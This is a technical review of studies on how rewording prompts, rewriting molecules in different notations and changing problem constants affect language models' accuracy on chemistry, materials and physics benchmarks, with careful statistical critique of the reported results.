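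Inae and colleagues don't report the split, so this is an inference, but their other results support it. Several models, including Gemma2 and DeepSeek-R1-Direct, had exactly the same accuracy under all four templates on each of the four classification tasks.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Gemma2 | DeepSeek-R1-Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | Does the molecule block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease? | 0.546 | 0.454 |
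| BBBP | Does it cross from the blood into the brain? | 0.230 | 0.770 |
| ClinTox | Did it fail clinical trials because of toxicity? | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| HIV | Does it stop HIV from multiplying? | 0.700 | 0.300 |

In every row the two accuracies add up to 1, as would happen if one model always answered "no" and the other always answered "yes".

Balanced accuracy is a score that doesn't reward such a default. It is the average of the accuracy on the molecules of each label. For a model that always gives the label of the 134 molecules, it is

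(134/134 + 0/14) / 2 = 50%

and for a model that always gives the other label, it is

(0/134 + 14/14) / 2 = 50%

Both models are at chance level, even though their ordinary accuracies are 81 points apart. Llama3's swing therefore probably reflects a change in its default answer. The wording did affect the model's output, but there is no sign that the better template brought out any knowledge of toxicity.

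A model may also have reversed the labels. The template that asks whether the compound failed makes the meaning of "yes" clear, but the one that tells the model to classify the molecule relies on the accompanying format instruction to define it. Reversing the labels would turn an accuracy of 0.905 into 0.095. Publishing how many molecules each model called toxic under each template would help distinguish these explanations.

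GPT-5.6-Luna's results are harder to interpret because they don't match either default exactly. Its best template gave 133 correct answers, which is consistent with a balanced accuracy anywhere from 50% to 94%. Its worst gave 35, which is consistent with 13% to 58%. The model may have called most of the molecules toxic with the worst template, but the published accuracies aren't enough to confirm that.

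Steady results also need to be compared with the score for a fixed answer. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.725 on the HIV task, with a standard deviation of only 0.023 across templates. Giving the same answer for all 100 molecules would score 0.700, so Claude's average was only two or three molecules better. Gemma2 scored exactly 0.700 on every template. However, a table that checks how well the 100 molecules represent the full set gives Gemma2 an accuracy of 0.950, and this inconsistency is unexplained.

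A task on functional groups gives better evidence of robustness. The model must say whether a molecule contains a certain group of atoms, and giving the same answer every time scores 0.500. Across eight conditions, with each template shown in two notations for the molecule, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.826 with a standard deviation of 0.009, and GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 0.881 with a standard deviation of 0.024. The model whose accuracy changed by 66 points on ClinTox changed little here. A chemist can identify a functional group from the structure, whereas failure in a clinical trial is usually impossible to predict from the structure alone. This fits the idea that wording matters most when a model is unsure, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested for option order.

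Default labels can't explain every swing in accuracy. When models balance chemical equations, their answers are lists of numbers, so there is no yes-or-no default to reverse. Falcon's accuracy on this task still ranged from 0.400 to 0.910, and GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 0.745 with a standard deviation of 0.203.

The limits on answer length may account for part of this. Inae and colleagues allowed 128 tokens for models that answer directly and 256 for models that write out their reasoning, and balancing an equation can take more. If one template leads a model to show its working and another leads it straight to the answer, the first response may reach the limit before giving the answer. The paper marks a result as "unable to complete" only when all of a model's responses are unusable, so the ordinary scores could include some cut-off answers. A user who sets no limit might see a smaller effect.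 Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show whether the limits contribute to the effect, but until then the figures for reasoning models are best read as results under tight limits.

### Rewording the question itself

ChemDIRT's templates change the sentence around a molecule. Kostić and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite whole MMLU questions, including the answer options. For the synonym edits, they told the model to replace words with synonyms but keep technical terms. For the sentence-structure edits, a grammar program identified the changes a sentence allowed, such as turning active voice into passive, and the language model made one of them. The synonym edits hurt performance much more, as the previous section reported.

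On MMLU, larger models lost more points when words were replaced with synonyms (the correlation between size and drop was 0.84), and Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust on this test. That conclusion doesn't account for headroom, since a small model that scores near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, can hardly drop further. The last column of the table divides each drop by the model's headroom.

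| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with synonyms | Share of headroom lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.5% | 9.5 points | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 20% |

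In each pair, the larger model loses a smaller share of its original score, though the Gemma models hardly differ. Large models thus seem weaker mostly because their original scores are higher.

Some of the drop must also come from questions that the synonym program damaged so that the right answer was no longer among the options, like the one on the hierarchy of needs. Kostić and colleagues don't say how many questions this affected or give separate results for chemistry, biology or physics. Although the scores fell, the edits barely changed the ranking of the models on MMLU, where the correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure.

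In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) studied a single science in more detail. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on undergraduate thermodynamics and used the 33 without diagrams for their wording experiments. They ran these experiments only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at a temperature of 0.7.

In their first experiment, Geißler and colleagues put 17 instructions in front of the questions and ran each one three times. Some were minimal, such as a plain request to answer. Others made an emotional appeal or told the model to reason in steps, suppress its reasoning, eliminate wrong options or act as an expert. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, a difference of about six questions. The researchers estimate the noise in a three-run average at about 3 percentage points. If all 17 instructions were equally good, noise alone would typically produce a gap of about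 10 points between the best and the worst, so the 18-point gap probably includes a real effect.

That effect is only partly due to wording, because instructions to suppress reasoning or eliminate options also change how the model works on the problem. Several of the lowest scores came from these two kinds of instruction. The minimal instructions did about as well as several elaborate ones that asked for reasoning. This fits the finding by Meincke and colleagues that GPT-4o had about the same overall accuracy on GPQA Diamond whether the prompt was a polite request or an order.

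In their second experiment, Geißler and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and had GPT-4o damage the questions and options in three ways, each at a moderate and a severe level. They ran every version ten times, which reduced the noise in each average to about 1.5 points.

| What they damaged | Original | Moderate damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and grammar | 52% | 40% | 43% |
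| Spelling and punctuation | 52% | 52% | 41% |
| Technical terms | 52% | 53% | 49% |

Severe spelling errors lowered scores by 11 points, while moderate ones had no effect. Replacing technical terms had little effect at either level. Making the questions less clear appears to have been the most harmful change, but the moderate version lowered scores slightly more than the severe one, a difference small enough to be noise.

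The clarity edits may also have changed the physics. One original question asks about a process "of an ideal gas" in which the internal energy and enthalpy stay the same, but both clarity versions say only "gas". The omission matters because these two quantities depend on temperature alone only in an ideal gas. Geißler and colleagues say that their edits preserved the physical content, but they also attribute the lower scores to reduced clarity removing essential constraints. If the edits did remove such constraints, some of the drop is a reasonable response to a worse question. The misspelled versions of the same question keep the word "ideal", so the 11-point drop for severe misspelling is cleaner evidence that models are sensitive to how a question is written.

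According to the methods section, Geißler and colleagues damaged only questions that GPT-4o usually got right, but the results section refers to all 33. The 52% accuracy on the original questions suggests that they used all 33, since accuracy would have been much higher on questions the model usually got right. Newer models did much better on the same original questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 88%, but the researchers didn't repeat the wording experiments on it.

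In *Evaluating the performance and robustness of LLMs in materials science*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 113 multiple-choice questions from a first-year university course. The questions covered mechanics, thermodynamics and crystal structures; 39 were easy, 40 medium and 34 hard. They edited the questions in five ways and ran each test three times.

- Replacing technical terms with synonyms lowered the scores of both GPT models slightly and raised DeepSeek-R1's slightly.
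- Reordering the sentences had little effect on the easy questions but more on the medium and hard ones.
- Converting and mixing units lowered every model's score. It was the only edit that took GPT-4o below 80% on the easy questions, and the one that hurt DeepSeek-R1 most.
- Adding irrelevant text from outside materials science did little harm to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.
- Adding unneeded facts and numbers from materials science was the most damaging edit for GPT-3.5. It cost GPT-4o some accuracy on the hard questions, and DeepSeek-R1 a little on the medium and hard ones.

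DeepSeek-R1 was the most robust of the three and often stayed above 90%. But with 34 hard questions, each one changes the score by about 3 percentage points, so a slight rise or fall may come from a single question. Two of the edits also change more than the wording. Mixing units adds a conversion, which makes the question harder even though the correct answer stays the same. Reordering sentences can change the sequence of events. In one hard question, a steel sample is loaded and "then completely unloaded", and swapping those two sentences would describe a different experiment.

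Wang and colleagues also tested LLM-Prop, a small model that other researchers had trained only to predict a crystal's band gap from a standardised description. The band gap is an energy that determines how well the crystal conducts electricity. Shuffling the description's sentences raised the model's average error by 13%, from 0.286 to 0.323 electronvolts. The descriptions used in training all followed the same pattern, so the model probably came to rely on it. Wang and colleagues recommend training on more varied templates.

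### Remedies

Inae and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation over several templates instead of a single score. This makes the result less dependent on one template, but the mean can be misleading when the scores fall into two groups. For Llama3 on ClinTox, the mean was 0.515 and the standard deviation 0.384. Together with the lowest and highest scores, these figures imply accuracies of about 0.10, 0.17, 0.89 and 0.91 for the four templates, none of them close to the mean. Listing all four scores would show this split and take little more space.

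Averaging the scores doesn't improve any single answer, but a user could ask the same question with several templates and take the most common answer. Llama3 seems to favour one default answer with two of the templates and the other default with the remaining two, so many votes would tie. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the same calculation puts three of the four templates above 0.70, so a vote would usually outweigh the bad template, though it might only restore the default answer that happens to suit the dataset. Voting helps most when a model's errors differ from one wording to the next, and it requires one extra call to the model for each extra template.

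Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried two ways of correcting models' choices for the effects of option order and report accuracy gains of up to 8 points. They also found that order mattered less when a model's first and second choices were next to each other near the top of the list. Fixing those two options in the positions they recommended shrank GPT-4's gap between the best and worst orders on a set of algebra questions to 15% of its original size. Much of that reduction is automatic, because fixing two of four options leaves only two of the 24 possible orders, so a search has far fewer chances to find a harmful one.

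A better instruction might also make models less sensitive to rewording. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as an expert in materials science and to reason step by step. Accuracy rose for almost every model and type of question, most of all for the older models, but DeepSeek-R1 did no better on the hard questions. They think the instruction works by making models more likely to answer in the expected format. But they left it out of their robustness tests, so their results don't show whether it reduces sensitivity to rewording.

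Developers could also train models on several wordings of the same question, as both Inae and colleagues and Kostić and colleagues suggest. Kostić and colleagues also mention a two-stage training method from 2024 with the same aim. Neither team tested such training on science questions.

The remaining idea is to correct the prompt before the model answers it. The thermodynamics results give a rough idea of how much this could help GPT-4o. A perfect spelling corrector would have recovered the 11 points lost to severe misspelling, but it would have gained nothing on the moderately misspelled questions, where GPT-4o lost no points. It couldn't have repaired the unclear version of the ideal-gas question, because nothing in that version shows that the word "ideal" is missing. A corrector can also introduce errors. If it changes "ethanal" to "ethanol", it turns a correctly spelled question into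 one about a different compound. A fair test would therefore also run the corrector on the clean questions and count how many correct answers become wrong.

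## Experiments that write the same molecule, drug or gene differently

People have to judge whether a paraphrase preserves a question's meaning, and they can easily get it wrong, as the reworded thermodynamics questions showed. For molecules, software can check whether two SMILES strings describe the same one. A program such as RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, reads each string, builds a graph of the molecule's atoms and bonds, and writes the canonical SMILES for that graph. If the canonical SMILES match, the molecules are the same. A researcher can therefore generate thousands of edits and check them all automatically, which makes this the cleanest test of whether a model's answer depends on the science or on the notation.

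### Aspirin in four strings

In the SMILES strings below, each letter is an atom, and hydrogen atoms are left out. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and matching digits mark two atoms that bond to close a ring. Lower-case letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, such as the benzene ring in aspirin.

| Form | Aspirin |
|---|---|
| Canonical | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` |
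| Randomised | `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` |
| Kekulé | `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` |
| Renumbered ring | `CC(=O)Oc7ccccc7C(=O)O` |

The first two strings list the same 13 atoms in a different order. The canonical string starts at the methyl group at one end of the molecule, and the randomised one at the acid group at the other.

| Part of aspirin | Position in the canonical string | Position in the randomised string |
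|---|---|---|
| Methyl carbon | 1 | 12 |
| Carbon next to it, and that carbon's double-bonded oxygen | 2, 3 | 11, 13 |
| Oxygen that links this group to the ring | 4 | 10 |
| Ring carbon attached to the linking oxygen | 5 | 9 |
| Four ring carbons with no group attached | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| Ring carbon attached to the acid group | 10 | 4 |
| Acid carbon | 11 | 2 |
| Acid group's two oxygens | 12, 13 | 3, 1 |

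Both strings encode the same bonds. The bond between the linking oxygen and the ring joins atoms 4 and 5 in the canonical string and atoms 10 and 9 in the randomised one. The digit 1 closes the ring between atoms 5 and 10 in the canonical string and between atoms 9 and 4 in the randomised one, which are the same two carbons. Checking all 13 bonds this way gives two identical graphs.

The Kekulé form represents the aromatic ring with alternating single and double bonds instead of lower-case letters. The last string differs from the canonical one only in the digit that closes the ring.

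Although the software proves that the molecule is the same, the correct answer can change if the question refers to the string. The answer to "How many rings does this molecule have?" is "one" for all four strings. But the answer to "Which atom is the methyl carbon?" is 1 for the canonical string and 12 for the randomised one, so randomising the string is an answer-changing edit for that question.

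### Randomised strings

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions about organic molecules that models had to answer without chemistry software. Four of the tasks came in two versions, one with the molecules written as canonical or nearly canonical strings and one with randomised strings.

- In the shortest-path task, the model counts the bonds between two marked atoms.
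- In atom mapping, it receives two strings for one molecule and matches every atom in one to its counterpart in the other, as in the aspirin table.
- In naming, it writes an IUPAC name for a SMILES string.
- In reaction prediction, it writes the product of a reaction as a SMILES string.

Atom mapping needs two different strings, so it has no canonical version. Its easier version uses semi-canonical strings, which start at a random atom and then follow the canonical rules. The table shows the accuracy of three reasoning models from 2025 before and after full randomisation.

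| Task | Questions | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 54 | 88.9% → 55.6% | 72.2% → 53.7% | 66.7% → 51.9% |
| Atom mapping | 92 | 62.0% → 50.0% | 53.3% → 39.1% | 56.5% → 52.2% |
| Naming | 100 | 29% → 28% | 44% → 33% | 30% → 10% |
| Reaction prediction | 45 | 55.6% → 64.4% | 62.2% → 48.9% | 53.3% → 37.8% |

The main text gives different figures for o3-mini-high on atom mapping, 69% with semi-canonical strings and 52% with randomised ones. That would be a drop of 17 points instead of 12, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

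Most scores fell. The largest drop for o3-mini-high was 33 points, in the shortest-path task, where the canonical strings always began with one of the two marked atoms. A model could therefore often estimate the distance from the other marked atom's position in the string, allowing for branches and rings. Randomising the string removes this shortcut, so the drop is partly due to the canonical score overstating how well the model could follow bonds through a molecule. Semi-canonical strings offer a similar shortcut in atom mapping, because whole stretches of the two strings can be identical and the model can match them character by character.

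o3-mini-high answered only four more of the 45 reaction questions correctly, too few to be statistically significant whatever the split between questions gained and lost. DeepSeek-R1 answered 20 fewer naming questions correctly, a drop that would be significant even with the least favourable split.

Runcie and colleagues report no repeated runs of unchanged questions, but three of their Gemini runs can serve as rough repeats. These used the three highest of several reasoning limits, and their answers averaged nearly the same length, about 12,000 to 13,300 tokens. With randomised strings, the shortest-path score fell by 24 points in one run, 9 in another and 19 in the third, so a single gap on 54 questions is a poor estimate of the effect's size. The direction is more reliable, because Gemini scored lower with randomised strings on all four tasks in all three runs.

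In the naming task, o3-mini-high named 29 molecules correctly from the canonical string and 28 from the randomised one. It named only 16 correctly from both, an all-variants accuracy of 16%. Another 13 were correct only from the canonical string and 12 only from the randomised one, so the result changed for 25 molecules although the score fell by only 1 point. Some of these changes would probably also have occurred if the model had seen the same string twice.

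A second set of naming questions used 30 molecules, each with six common chemical groups attached to a benzene ring. o3-mini-high named 25 of them correctly from canonical strings but only 9 from randomised strings. A randomised string can place the rest of the ring inside several layers of brackets, which may make it harder to tell where each group is attached. It can also start in the middle of a group. In one carbon-counting question, the string began with `C(C)O`, an unusual way of writing the group that a canonical string would write as `CCO`. The published summary of o3-mini-high's reasoning describes this beginning as ambiguous and then uses the wrong reading. The final count was still correct because both readings contain two carbons.

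Scoring can also hide the effects of notation. DeepSeek-R1 often did not follow the requested answer format, and it scored 0% on both versions of the shortest-path task until Runcie and colleagues added a program to extract its answers. Comparing those two scores would have made the model look robust to the change in notation.

### Kekulé forms

The models tested in ChemIQ are no longer current. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues report in *MolecularIQ* (January 2026) that general models have since come close to the maximum score on many of ChemIQ's tasks. Their own benchmark has 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, and they asked 38 models with downloadable weights each question three times. For each molecule, they chose at random whether to randomise the string and, separately, whether to use the Kekulé form.

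To answer a counting question, a model gives a number, such as how many aromatic rings a molecule has. To answer an indexing question, it lists the positions in the string of the atoms in those rings. Indexing answers are harder to guess, and they change when the atoms are written in a different order. The table shows the best model overall, GPT-OSS 120B at its high reasoning setting, and two other strong models.

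| Model and task | Canonical | Randomised | Kekulé | Randomised Kekulé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, counting | 49.5% | 47.2% | 42.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, indexing | 47.2% | 43.6% | 36.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen-3 235B, counting | 38.0% | 39.2% | 36.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-3 235B, indexing | 38.5% | 37.5% | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, counting | 37.6% | 38.5% | 33.6% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, indexing | 34.6% | 33.8% | 18.9% | 14.4% |

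In Bartmann and colleagues' detailed results, randomising the notation without other changes made little difference, and it slightly raised the counting scores of several models, including Qwen-3 235B and DeepSeek-R1. The Kekulé form lowered scores much more, most of all on indexing. Bartmann and colleagues nevertheless write that performance drops under every change of notation for all of their ten best models.

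A Kekulé string describes the same molecule as the canonical string, but its aromatic rings are harder to recognize. The canonical string for aspirin marks the aromatic ring with lower-case letters. In the Kekulé string, the model has to notice six carbons in a ring with alternating double bonds and infer that the ring is aromatic. When Bartmann and colleagues examined reasoning that had led to wrong answers, relying on lower-case letters was among the common mistakes. So the edit makes some questions harder without changing their meaning, much as mixed units did in materials science.

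Some of the gap may come from differences between the molecules, because each one was written in only one of the four forms. Two 50/50 random choices should have produced four groups of about equal size, but the published standard errors imply that the Kekulé groups had only about a third as many questions as the others. This may be because molecules without an aromatic ring have no separate Kekulé form, so the software counted them with the ordinary strings. The Kekulé groups would then contain only molecules with aromatic rings, which may be harder in any notation. Asking each question in all four forms would remove the problem.

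Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. Randomising the strings lowered its score by 15 points on ChemIQ's shortest-path questions and 20 on its naming questions, but by less than 1 point on MolecularIQ's indexing questions. The two teams ran slightly different versions of the model, since Bartmann and colleagues used a copy compressed to a 4-bit number format, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Carbon atoms are equally easy to count whatever the order of the string, whereas a path between two atoms is easier to see when the string follows it. A model's sensitivity to randomised SMILES is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task was used to measure it.

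### SMILES, IUPAC names and lists of atoms

Changing a molecule's SMILES string to its IUPAC name alters the text more than reordering the string does. Aspirin's IUPAC name, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, doesn't list the atoms. The reader has to know that "benzoic acid" stands for a benzene ring with an acid group and that "2-acetyloxy" is a group attached to the neighbouring ring carbon.

Runcie, Imrie and Deane compared such notations on a much larger scale in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (May 2026). They also designed MolJSON, which gives every atom a label and lists every bond as a pair of labels. In their shortest-path test, models counted the bonds between two halogen atoms in 2,919 molecules, each presented in three notations. GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the questions correctly with MolJSON, 92.2% with SMILES and 82.7% with IUPAC names.

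The three scores cover the same molecules, so the all-variants accuracy must lie between 73.4% and 82.7%. The upper limit is the lowest of the three scores, and the lower limit assumes that GPT-5 never failed on the same molecule in two notations. GPT-5 had the most trouble with IUPAC names when the molecules had fused rings, which share a bond. It ran at its low reasoning setting, and the differences might be smaller with more reasoning.

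Other tests in the study separate reading a notation from writing it. GPT-5 converted SMILES to MolJSON correctly for 92.3% of 9,201 molecules, but SMILES to IUPAC names for only 43.5%. The input was the same, so most of the naming failures must have arisen while the model was writing the name. When asked to invent a molecule that met a list of conditions, GPT-5 succeeded 95.3% of the time in MolJSON, 76.3% with IUPAC names and 64.0% in SMILES. An experiment that changes the notation of both the question and the answer therefore can't show which change caused an error. Part of MolJSON's advantage in writing may also come from the set-up, because the software restricted the model's output to the MolJSON format but didn't prevent badly formed SMILES strings.

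Runcie and colleagues conclude that models handle molecules better when the notation lists atoms and bonds explicitly, but one of their own results complicates this. MOL V2000, an older file format, also lists atoms and bonds, yet GPT-5-mini converted it to SMILES correctly only 15.0% of the time, less often than it converted IUPAC names or MolJSON. It converted 81.7% of MOL files to MolJSON correctly, but apparently by copying, since every correct answer kept the file's atom numbers. MOL files may be harder to convert to SMILES because they identify an atom by its line in the list, so the model has to count lines to find atom 14, whereas MolJSON prints the label next to the atom.

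Runcie and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations* (Yan, Chen and Cho, 2025), as evidence that notation affects performance. The newest commercial models can be steady on easier questions. In the functional-group task by Inae and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy hardly varied across four templates and two notations.

### How a rewritten string can mislead a model

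Lost shortcuts, missing aromaticity marks and errors in writing explain part of these results. Another proposed cause lies in how a model receives text.

1. A program called a tokeniser cuts the string into tokens before the model processes it. It prefers character sequences that were common in the text its developers used to build it, whether or not they correspond to chemical units.
2. A frequent sequence can become a single token. Suppose that `c1ccccc1`, the usual way of writing a benzene ring, is one.
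3. If a researcher renumbers the ring, the tokeniser no longer finds that sequence. It might cut `c7ccccc7` into `c`, `7`, `ccccc` and `7`.
4. The model now has to work out from four tokens that six carbons form a ring, where before it could rely on one familiar token.

Bartmann and colleagues tested renumbering by replacing the ring digits with random numbers between 1 and 100. This keeps the atoms in the same order, so the correct answers don't change, even for indexing. Among the Qwen-3 models, the largest had the smallest drop in performance on counting, but the 30B model had the smallest drop on indexing.

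| Model | Counting, original → renumbered | Indexing, original → renumbered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 11.2% → 8.4% | 4.6% → 2.7% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 12.6% → 11.0% | 5.8% → 5.4% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 20.4% → 17.3% | 13.2% → 13.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 33.6% → 33.0% | 31.5% → 30.1% |

Tokenisation could explain these drops, but a simpler possible explanation is that such notation is rare in training text. Chemists and their software nearly always number rings from 1, so a model may handle a ring numbered 58 badly even if the tokeniser cuts every string into single characters. Training two models that differ only in their tokenisers would help separate the explanations.

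Results from small models trained for chemistry may not apply to general models. The best chemistry model in MolecularIQ answered 8.7% of all questions correctly, compared with 47.5% for GPT-OSS 120B. Relative changes are misleading when scores are this low. For example, the counting score of LlaSMol, a chemistry model with 7 billion parameters, improved by 125% when the strings were both randomised and in Kekulé form. But the score only rose from 1.3% to 3.0%, which is almost no evidence of how the model processes molecules.

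### Drug and gene names

A drug can have several common names besides its systematic name and SMILES strings. "Aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" are the same compound, as are "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen". A model can recall facts about aspirin from the many texts that use the word, but it has to work out the structure from a randomised SMILES string, which may appear in none of those texts. A failure after a change of drug name therefore suggests that the model associates the fact with one name rather than with the substance.

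In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic drug names in medical exam questions and found that models became less accurate. Models from that time are now obsolete, and there is little recent evidence on drug names. There is even less on gene and protein names, and results from chemistry can't replace measurements in biology.

Tests that swap drug or gene names are harder to build than tests that rewrite molecules, because the names don't always correspond one to one. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, but Tylenol PM also contains a sedating antihistamine. HER2 and ERBB2 are two names for one human gene, but NAT1 is the official symbol of one gene and an older alias of another, EIF4G2. A program that replaced "EIF4G2" with "NAT1" could turn a question about one gene into a question about the other. A researcher would have to exclude ambiguous aliases or have an expert check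 each swap, whereas software can rewrite a molecule without that judgement.

DNA sequences would allow a stricter test. Each strand of a DNA molecule determines the other, so the same double-stranded piece can be written as ATGC or, read from the other strand, as GCAT. A short program can convert one into the other and confirm that they match. As with SMILES, the question must not depend on the reading direction or on positions in the sequence.

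### Remedies for sensitivity to notation

The simplest remedy is to convert every molecule to canonical SMILES before prompting the model. All valid strings for a molecule then produce the same prompt, and any remaining variation comes from rerunning it. Software can also convert many IUPAC names to structures. Runcie and colleagues used one such program, OPSIN, to score the naming task, accepting any name that it converted to the right molecule.

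Converting each molecule's string to a canonical form makes answers consistent but not necessarily correct. A model that misreads the canonical string will misread it however the molecule was originally written. If the question refers to atom positions, the software has to renumber those as well. The software also won't detect a valid string for the wrong molecule.

Software can also convert to a notation that the model reads more reliably. For GPT-5 on shortest paths, MolJSON raised accuracy by 6 points over SMILES and cut the average output from 1,854 tokens to 1,021. (The same software could have computed the path itself without error. The conversion is more useful for questions with no exact procedure, such as how to design a molecule, but Runcie and colleagues didn't test those.)

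Developers could instead train models on many strings for each molecule, but earlier chemistry work gives mixed guidance. A 2019 paper cited by Runcie and colleagues reports that randomised strings improve small models built to generate molecules, whereas Bartmann and colleagues note that training on canonical strings improved LlaSMol. Both findings can be right. Randomised training prepares a model for any form of string. With canonical training, a small model has fewer forms to learn and works well as long as users also supply canonical strings. Neither result shows how training on many strings would affect a large general model.

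A user who can't retrain the model could ask the question with two equivalent strings and treat disagreement as a warning. In the o3-mini-high naming results, a user who accepted a name only when both strings produced names for the same molecule would keep the 16 molecules that the model named correctly both times and lose 25 that it named correctly only once. The number of wrong names accepted would depend on how often the model makes the same mistake twice, which the published totals don't show. For naming, a better check is to use software to turn the name back into a structure and compare it with the original molecule.

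Disagreement between a model's answers to two notations for the same molecule is a more useful warning when no program can verify the answer, as with whether a compound is toxic. The warning fails for models that apparently gave every ClinTox molecule the same label, because their answers would never disagree. It also requires a second call to the model, which the user could instead use to repeat the original prompt. To justify changing the notation, a study would have to show that disagreement between two notations catches more errors than disagreement between two runs of the same prompt.

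## Experiments that change the numbers or conditions of a problem

Researchers test whether a model has memorised an answer by changing a number or a condition in the problem and checking whether the model finds the new answer.

Take a stone that falls from a bridge, with gravity at 9.81 m/s² and no air resistance.

| Problem | Equation | Time to land |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from 20 m | *h* = ½*gt*² | 2.02 s |
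| Dropped from 35 m | *h* = ½*gt*² | 2.67 s |
| Thrown down at 5 m/s from 20 m | *h* = *vt* + ½*gt*² | 1.57 s |

The second problem uses the same equation with a new number. A model that solves only the first may have recalled its answer, or it may calculate unreliably and have got the first one right by luck. The wrong answer can help distinguish these explanations. For the 35 m drop, 2.02 s looks like recall because it is the answer to the first problem, while 2.76 s looks like a slip because the correct answer is 2.67 s.

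The third problem needs a different equation because the stone is already moving at the start. A model that answers 2.02 s may have recalled that answer or calculated it with the equation for a dropped stone. Changing both the height and the initial speed would show which error the model made. For a stone thrown down at 5 m/s from 35 m, the correct answer is 2.21 s, the recalled answer would be 2.02 s, and the dropped-stone equation gives 2.67 s.

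### New constants in physics problems

*ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains two sets of physics problems with numerical answers. The first has 400 graduate-level or Olympiad problems with fixed text. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 43% of them. The second has 100 easier problems and a program that changes their constants. The released version has three variants of each problem, and answers must be within 1% of the correct value.

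The researchers tested 15 model configurations, all from 2025 or earlier, and report that performance declined by an average of 22.5% when the constants changed. They take this as evidence that the models rely on memorisation.

Average accuracy on the set of 100 problems fell from 69.5% to 47.0%, a drop of 22.5 percentage points, or 32% in relative terms.

However, the changed score would usually be lower even if new constants made no difference, because it counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all three variants, while the original score counts one answer per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning solved 75% of the original problems, and solved all three variants for 53% of problems. If it had a 75% chance of solving each variant, independently of the others, it would solve all three only 42% of the time (0.75³).

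The published scores limit how many single variants Gemini could have solved. It failed 47 of the 100 problems, and each failure means one, two or three wrong answers. Its accuracy on single variants was therefore between 53% and 84%, which includes the original 75%. For all 15 configurations, the range calculated this way includes the original score. The results are therefore consistent with changing the constants having a large effect or none. Reporting the accuracy on single variants would show how large the effect is, as would scoring three unchanged reruns of each problem in the same way.

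Memorisation is also a weaker explanation than it seems, because the "original" problems were already reworded versions of the published ones. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the scenarios and a reviewer paraphrase each question, to reduce overlap with training text. A model might still recognise the method or the numbers, but word-for-word recall would help little.

They also report smaller relative losses for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems, but the table gives this claim little support. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had the largest drop, at 28 points. DeepSeek-R1 lost 22 points and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 lost 20, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 23 points both with and without its reasoning mode.

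Errors in the answer key may also cause low scores, and they do more damage when every variant must be right, since one wrong key fails the whole problem. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review problems from six other physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and found that the grading or the problem itself was at fault in 148. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. ABench-Physics avoids that particular mistake because it requires plain numbers, but it wasn't among the six, and nobody knows how many of its keys are wrong.

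### Missing knowledge or failed calculation

In *EngiBench*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote three variants of engineering problems to find out why models fail. The variants of the falling stone problem might look like this.

| Variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | The numbers and the context | "A spanner falls from a crane 35 m high. How long does it take to land?" |
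| Knowledge-enhanced | Added formulas, constants or definitions | The 20 m problem, with *h* = ½*gt*² and the value of *g* |
| Mathematical | No physical context | "Solve 20 = 4.905*t*² for positive *t*." |

A model that fails the original question but succeeds when given the formula probably didn't know the formula or didn't think to use it. If it succeeds only on the mathematical version, it can calculate but can't turn the description into an equation. If it fails even the mathematical version, calculation is at least part of the difficulty.

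On multi-step problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.4% under the perturbed variant. It gained 16.6% from the added knowledge and another 15.5% from the mathematical form. Its main difficulty was apparently setting up the problem, since it did much better when that was done for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2% under the perturbed variant and gained 2.4% and 2.5% under the other two. The perturbed variant changes the story as well as the numbers, so these losses can't be attributed to the numbers alone.

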